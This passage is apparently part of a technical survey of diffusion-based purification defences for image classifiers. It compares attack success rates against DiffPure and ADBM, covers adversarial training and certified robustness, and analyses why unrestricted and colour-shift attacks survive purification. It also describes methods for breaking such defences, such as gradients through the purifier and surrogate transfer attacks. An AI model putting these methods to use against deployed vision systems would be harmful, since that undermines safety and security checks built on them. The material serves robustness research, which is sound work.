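This holds for any two collections of pictures, including horses and zebras, so it doesn't show that noise removes the attack before it removes the object. For that claim, Nie and colleagues rely on adversarial changes being small and local, but the changes in an unrestricted attack don't have to be.

The second theorem limits the distance between the purified picture $\hat x$ and the clean original $x$. With high probability,

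$$\lVert \hat x - x\rVert \le \lVert\delta\rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma\, C_2$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's change, $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Nie and colleagues use it to argue that $t^*$ should be no larger than necessary. But the right-hand side is never smaller than $\lVert\delta\rVert$, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, point out, so the theorem can't show that purification removes any of the change. It is also very loose. For a 224 by 224 picture at step 150, the middle term alone is more than 285, which is the distance between two pictures that differ by about 94 levels out of 255 in every colour value.

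### Fine patterns and broad changes

Under the standard noise schedule, the picture has a weight of 0.888 at step 150 and the noise has a weight of 0.460. Diffusion models usually store colours on a scale from −1 to 1, where a change of 8/255 becomes about 0.063. For a single colour value, the ratio of the attacker's signal to the noise is then

$$\frac{0.888 \times 0.063}{0.460} \approx 0.12$$

Now suppose the attack instead shifts one colour channel by 0.3 over a whole patch of 32 by 32 pixels, as a soft shadow might. Averaging over the patch's 1,024 values reduces the noise by a factor of 32, so the ratio for the average is

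$$\frac{0.888 \times 0.3}{0.460/32} \approx 18.5$$

Averaging doesn't help the pixel attack in the same way if its changes go up and down at random, because they largely cancel. The ratio for the patch average stays at about 0.12.

The denoiser estimates which natural picture could have produced the noisy one. A shadow or a different shade of fur is still visible under this much noise, and the denoiser tends to keep it because natural pictures contain such things. Fine adversarial patterns are rare in natural pictures, so the denoiser tends to replace them with ordinary detail.

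The noise doesn't completely destroy the fine pattern, though. Anyone who knew the pattern exactly could compare it with the noisy picture across all 150,528 values at once, and the ratio of pattern to noise would be about $0.12 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 47$. The pattern usually disappears because the denoiser's training didn't include it, so an attacker with access to the purifier can search for a pattern that the denoiser happens to preserve.

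An adversarial image made with a diffusion model has an advantage against purification. Denoising has already removed much of what a denoiser tends to remove, and the attacker kept the image because it still fooled a classifier afterwards. It resembles the error on the line in the earlier two-dimensional example, which projection left unchanged.

How much this helps probably depends on the noise level each process reaches. Diff-PGD tests its changes with noise up to step 3 of 50, roughly step 60 of 1,000. DiffPure goes to step 150, where the noise is about three times as strong relative to the picture, so it can still remove changes that survived Diff-PGD's own denoising. DiffAttack alters a code at about step 250, so its changes should be harder to undo. AdvDiff falls between these two attacks because its guidance apparently acts during the last fifth of the steps, most of which DiffPure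 repeats without guidance.

### How many images get through

Dai and colleagues, who developed AdvDiff, tested several attacks against DiffPure on ImageNet classes. The table shows their success rates.

| Attack | ResNet-50, no defence | ResNet-50 with DiffPure | WideResNet50-2 with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 22.2% | 20.6% |
| GAN attack (BigGAN) | 96.8% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
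| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 30.6% | 27.6% |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 99.8% | 41.6% | 38.5% |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 75.2% | 70.5% |

DiffPure reduces every success rate, but by very different amounts. After purification, most targeted AdvDiff images no longer fool ResNet-50, but three quarters of the untargeted ones still do.

The comparison includes no error rate for unattacked pictures, so these rates don't show how many attacks survived. Nie and colleagues found that ResNet-50 behind DiffPure misclassified 32.2% of clean ImageNet photographs, and Jiang and colleagues found 15.4% on an easier set. The rate could differ again for the generated pictures that Dai and colleagues used. AutoAttack's 22.2% is a rough upper limit for the missing error rate, because an attack should seldom make a classifier more accurate. By that estimate, DiffAttack adds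 at least 8 percentage points, targeted AdvDiff 19 and untargeted AdvDiff 53. Only the last increase is so large that the choice of a plausible baseline would hardly affect the conclusion.

Coming from a denoiser can't fully explain why these images survive purification, because images from BigGAN, which isn't a denoiser, survived about as often as those from targeted AdvDiff. Flipped labels may explain some of the BigGAN images' survival. If an image requested as a horse actually shows a zebra, a purifier will return a clean picture of a zebra, and the test will count the classifier's correct answer of "zebra" as a successful attack. In Dai and colleagues' small study of digits, participants reported many more flips for the GAN attack than for AdvDiff.

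Untargeted AdvDiff probably survives so often for the same reason that it transfers well. Its push away from the correct label doesn't fade, so the small changes that purification makes are less likely to restore it. Its images are also lower in quality than the targeted version's, so some of the extra survival may come from larger or more damaging changes to the image.

Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that developed JAD, provide a second test on 100 ImageNet classes, with attackers who knew nothing about the defence. ADBM is their own purifier. Unlike the previous table, this one shows accuracy, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

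| Defence | No attack | Natural Color Fool | DiffAttack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, two networks | 78.8%, 79.5% | 3.8% (one network) | 21.5%, 28.5% | 29.4%, 49.8% |
| DiffPure | 77.3% | 30.1% | 39.8% | 71.9% |
| ADBM | 79.5% | 33.9% | 42.8% | 72.4% |

If the unattacked figures apply to the same photographs, DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy by about 37 points, while Diff-PGD lowered it by only 5. This gap fits the difference in noise levels, but Diff-PGD also changes its photographs less, and its images may have transferred poorly even before purification.

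### Colour

Natural Color Fool was the most effective of the three attacks against DiffPure, although it uses no diffusion model. Nie and colleagues had named colour as one of DiffPure's two main limitations. They say that diffusion models are sensitive to image colours and that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions.

The earlier calculation helps explain why. Suppose an attacker shifts one colour channel by 0.05, about 6 levels out of 255, over an entire 224 by 224 picture. Averaged over the 50,176 values in that channel, this tint has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 22 at step 150. The purifier can therefore recover the tint accurately, and will usually treat it as part of the picture because real photographs vary in tint. Adding enough noise to hide the colours would also hide most of the object.

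The other limitation is time. Li and colleagues measured about 4.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture with 100 denoising steps on an RTX 3090 graphics card. They found that a deterministic sampler could purify a picture in one step, taking 0.06 seconds, with little loss of robustness.

### Optimising against the purifier

The attackers in these comparisons did not account for the purifier when they made their images. A white-box attacker can instead treat the purifier and classifier as a single model and search for an image that it misclassifies. This requires the gradient through the whole denoising process, which is hard to calculate. Storing every step takes a lot of memory, gradients can vanish or explode over so many network passes, and the random noise changes the result from run to run.

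Nie and colleagues had tried to account for this. They calculated gradients by solving a second differential equation, which keeps memory use constant, and averaged over 20 random runs. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers were still 70.6% and 71.3% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, found a stronger way to attack DiffPure. Their method has nothing to do with the latent-code attack of the same name, so "Kang et al.'s attack" is a safer label. It solves the memory problem with gradient checkpointing, as one version of APA does, by recalculating one short segment of the process at a time. To give the optimiser useful gradients along the way, it also adds a second loss:

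$$\max_{x_a}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[\,a(t)\; d(x_t, x_t')\,\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, $x_t$ is the picture at step $t$ while DiffPure adds noise, $x_t'$ is the picture at the same step while DiffPure removes it, $d$ is the distance between them and $a(t)$ is a weight. Increasing this distance pushes the purifier towards a bad reconstruction. Kang and colleagues found that applying this loss at steps throughout the process worked better than applying it only near the beginning or the end.

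| Classifier behind DiffPure | Limit | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, Nie and colleagues' attack | Accuracy, Kang et al.'s attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 46.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 90.1% | 71.3% | 45.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 0.5 | 91.0% | 78.6% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 28.1% |
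| DeiT-S (transformer), ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 73.6% | 43.2% | 32.8% |

In the ImageNet comparison, Kang and colleagues give the noise level as 0.015, a tenth of what Nie and colleagues used, yet the unattacked accuracies are identical to the published ones. The 0.015 is probably a misprint. If it isn't, the attack was tested against a much weaker purifier than the original.

### How weak evaluations flattered DiffPure

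Li and colleagues argue that much of DiffPure's reputation came from attacks that were too weak. They compared its evaluations on CIFAR-10, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. DiffPure's accuracy was 81.4% against an attack that used a crude approximation of the gradient, 71.3% in the original evaluation, and 53.5% and 51.1% in two later ones. Their own attack lowered it to 45.8%.

That attack is ordinary PGD with exact gradients. It takes 200 steps and averages each gradient over 20 purification runs. Against the original DiffPure, which uses 100 denoising steps, it runs the diffusion network 400,000 times per picture. Doubling the number of PGD steps or purification runs made no further difference.

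Kang et al.'s attack, which uses an additional loss, reached nearly the same accuracy, so accurate gradients and enough averaging seem to matter more than that loss.

Randomness also appears to help less under the stronger evaluation. Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% accuracy with random denoising and 39.9% with a deterministic version, and suggested that the randomness protects the classifier. Under the attack by Li and colleagues, accuracy was 45.8% with random denoising and 41.2% with deterministic DDIM denoising. The two papers didn't use identical set-ups, but most of the original advantage apparently came from the difficulty of calculating gradients through random steps.

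All these attacks on the complete defence stayed within a norm limit. An unrestricted attacker could include the purifier in the attack loop in the same way, but adjust a latent code instead of pixels. This attacker should be at least as successful, having more freedom to change the picture, but someone would need to check that people still saw the original class.

Purification works much better against attackers who can only send queries. Against RayS, Square and SPSA, three query attacks that make small pixel changes, DiffPure kept between 90.3% and 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to its 92.5% without an attack. The best adversarially trained classifier in the test kept between 76.3% and 82.1%. Random noise hides the small differences between queries that these attacks measure. Changes made through a picture's latent code would probably survive the noise more often.

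### Training the purifier on attacked images

ADBM changes how the purifier's diffusion model trains. DiffPure's model learned only from noised clean images, and Li and colleagues argue that a noised attack image differs noticeably from those. They therefore continue training the model on inputs $\tilde x_t$ that add part of an attacker's change $\delta$ to the usual noised picture $x_t$:

$$\tilde x_t = x_t + w_t\,\delta, \qquad w_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{1/\bar\alpha_t - 1}{1/\bar\alpha_T - 1}$$

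Here $T$ is the noise level at which purification begins. The weight $w_t$ falls from $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ at $t = T$, which is the coefficient of $\delta$ in the noised attack image, to zero at $t = 0$. The network therefore learns to remove the attack gradually, together with the noise. Three PGD steps produce the changes, which are limited to 8/255 and chosen to fool the classifier after denoising. The extra training takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

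Under strong white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, ADBM raised accuracy from 42.2% to 47.7% for $L_\infty$ changes, the type used in training. Accuracy also rose for two types not used in training, from 44.3% to 49.6% for $L_1$, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and from 60.8% to 63.3% for $L_2$. On the 100 ImageNet classes, ADBM gained about 3 points against each of these three types. It gained a similar amount against two of the unrestricted attacks, 3 points for DiffAttack and about 4 for Natural Color Fool, although the extra training used only small pixel changes. It gained half a point against Diff-PGD, which DiffPure already handled well.

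### When one broken purifier exposes others

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that defenders gain little protection from keeping their choice of purifier secret or switching between several at random. The team, which is separate from HAM's developers, attacked a simple version of DiffPure with three DDIM denoising steps and tested the resulting images on eight other purifiers. These included blurring filters, JPEG compression, DiffPure itself and several newer diffusion purifiers, two of them from 2025.

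Wang and colleagues' attack, PGDTransfer, runs PGD for 40 steps with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and averages gradients over five purification runs. It fooled the classifier behind the other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average. They counted only pictures that every system had classified correctly before the attack, which avoids the baseline problem in the AdvDiff comparison.

To see why the attack transfers, they added random changes to a picture and recorded which colour values still responded unpredictably after purification. These values overlapped between quite different types of purifier. Stronger purifiers left fewer of them, but an attack confined to those values could also work on weaker purifiers. Attacks made on weak purifiers transferred poorly to the diffusion purifiers.

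Full access to the classifier gave the attacker an important advantage. Every system used the same ordinary ResNet-50 after purification. Wang and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the purifier's effect, but the 80.4% therefore doesn't apply to an unknown purifier in front of an unknown classifier.

The result also casts doubt on purifiers that block gradients, because an attacker who has a suitable surrogate purifier doesn't need the target's gradient. Wang and colleagues list IWMFDiff, a diffusion purifier from 2025, as non-differentiable, so an attacker can't compute an exact gradient through it. They didn't test IWMFDiff, but their targets did include JPEG compression, which is also non-differentiable.

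The study used only norm-bounded images. Wang and colleagues chose the small limit because at 16/255 an attack may succeed simply by damaging the picture. Unrestricted attacks can change a picture far more, so a similar test of them would also need to control for damage.

### What adversarial training protects against

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for one set of changes, and results collected by Nie and colleagues show how specific that protection can be. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three attacks.

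| Changes used in training | No attack | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_2$, 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| $L_2$ | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |

Training on bent pictures gave almost no protection against pixel changes, and training on pixel changes gave little against bending.

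Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual adversarial training tries to cover more kinds of change at once. It limits the attacker by a distance between neural-network features, much like LPIPS, instead of a pixel distance. In the version shown, the features come from the classifier itself. Its worst result was 30.2%, while each of the others had a worst result of 7.8% or less. However, it did worse than each specialist on that specialist's own attack, and it lost a few points on clean pictures. An edit that replaces a large part of the picture can also easily exceed the distance limit.

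Unrestricted attacks expose the same weakness. On MNIST, Dai and colleagues found that adversarial training cut PGD's success rate against a small network, LeNet5, from 99.8% to 25.6%. It cut AdvDiff's only from 94.2% to 88.6%, and the 2018 GAN attack's from 88.5% to 79.4%. On ImageNet, AutoAttack succeeded 56.2% of the time against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, DiffAttack 88.4% and AdvDiff 92.4%. Part of each ImageNet figure is probably ordinary error, because Nie and colleagues' comparison shows that an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier may mislabel more than a third of clean photographs.

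Adversarial training looks better if the images come from another network. Dai and colleagues also made images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on eight defences:

| Defence | AutoAttack | DiffAttack | AdvDiff, targeted | AdvDiff, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained Inception | 14.6% | 30.9% | 19.4% | 60.1% |
| AdvProp (trained on clean and attacked images) | 69.6% | 85.1% | 89.7% | 95.3% |
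| DiffPure | 22.2% | 30.6% | 41.6% | 75.2% |
| HGD (a trained denoising network) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 17.8% | 53.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 20.6% | 23.7% | 17.4% | 56.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | 38.9% | 40.8% | 47.6% | 82.8% |
| NRP (a trained purifier) | 39.4% | 38.5% | 45.2% | 74.2% |
| Fewer colour levels | 19.8% | 20.1% | 15.8% | 52.6% |

On average, targeted AdvDiff succeeded 36.8% of the time and AutoAttack 30.7%. But AutoAttack did better against three of the eight defences, so the claim that unrestricted images generally evade defences built for pixel noise is too broad. The claim holds much better for untargeted AdvDiff, which had the highest success rate against all eight. Success rates against AdvProp are so high, even for AutoAttack, that this classifier may have mislabelled many of the images even without an attack.

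Adversarial training has an advantage over purification against the kinds of changes used in training. On Li and colleagues' 100 ImageNet classes, two adversarially trained networks kept 47.2% and 50.3% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks at 4/255, while DiffPure kept 22.2%. Under $L_2$ attacks, DiffPure did better, with 58.4% accuracy compared with 25.0% and 23.8% for the networks. Wang and colleagues also found that direct PGD attacks at 4/255 fooled four adversarially trained classifiers between 14.2% and 42.0% of the time, and that attacks transferred between them only 5.8% of the time on average.

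### Training on generated images

Diffusion models can also supply ordinary images as extra training data. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison by Li and colleagues had used about 50 million generated images. It kept 70.7% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks, the type used in its training, compared with 65.9% for an earlier classifier of the same architecture trained without diffusion-generated data. The extra images hardly helped against other types of attack. Accuracy was 8.5% under $L_1$ attacks and 29.0% under $L_2$ attacks, compared with 8.3% and 27.6% for the earlier classifier.

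Another defence is to train the classifier on generated adversarial examples, which should help most against the generator that made them. The 2019 GAN study found that an attacker can respond by training the generator against the new classifier. With diffusion attacks, a classifier trained on AdvDiff images might learn to resist late changes to texture and outline but remain vulnerable to a new colour scheme or a deeper edit of the latent code. The training images would also need checking, because if some of the pictures labelled "horse" showed zebras, the classifier would learn the wrong boundary.

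### Certificates for small changes

The success rates for all these defences depend on how good the attacks are. A certificate is instead a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, due to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label has at most $p_B$, no change with an $L_2$ size below

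$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the output, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse normal distribution function. In practice the probabilities are estimates from a sample, so the certificate holds with high confidence. DiffPure-style denoising can improve the classifier's accuracy on the noisy copies and so enlarge the radius, although Li and colleagues consider the repeated sampling too slow for most practical uses.

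With $\sigma = 0.5$ on a colour scale of 0 to 1, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the certified radius is about 1.16. That is a strong guarantee for a change concentrated in a few pixels, but small changes spread over a whole picture add up. Brightening a 224 by 224 photograph by one level out of 255 moves it by $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.52$, which is already outside the radius. The soft shadow from the earlier example, 0.3 on the scale from −1 to 1, moves it by 4.8.

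The certificate guarantees nothing outside the radius, though the classifier may well still label the brighter photograph correctly. The 2018 GAN images that fooled certified digit classifiers fell outside the radius their certificates covered.

A larger radius needs more noise, and enough noise makes the object unrecognisable. A radius large enough to include every harmless change of lighting, pose or background would also include pictures of other classes, since photographs of two different animals on the same lawn can be closer in pixel distance than two photographs of one animal. An accurate classifier could not give every image within that radius the same label.
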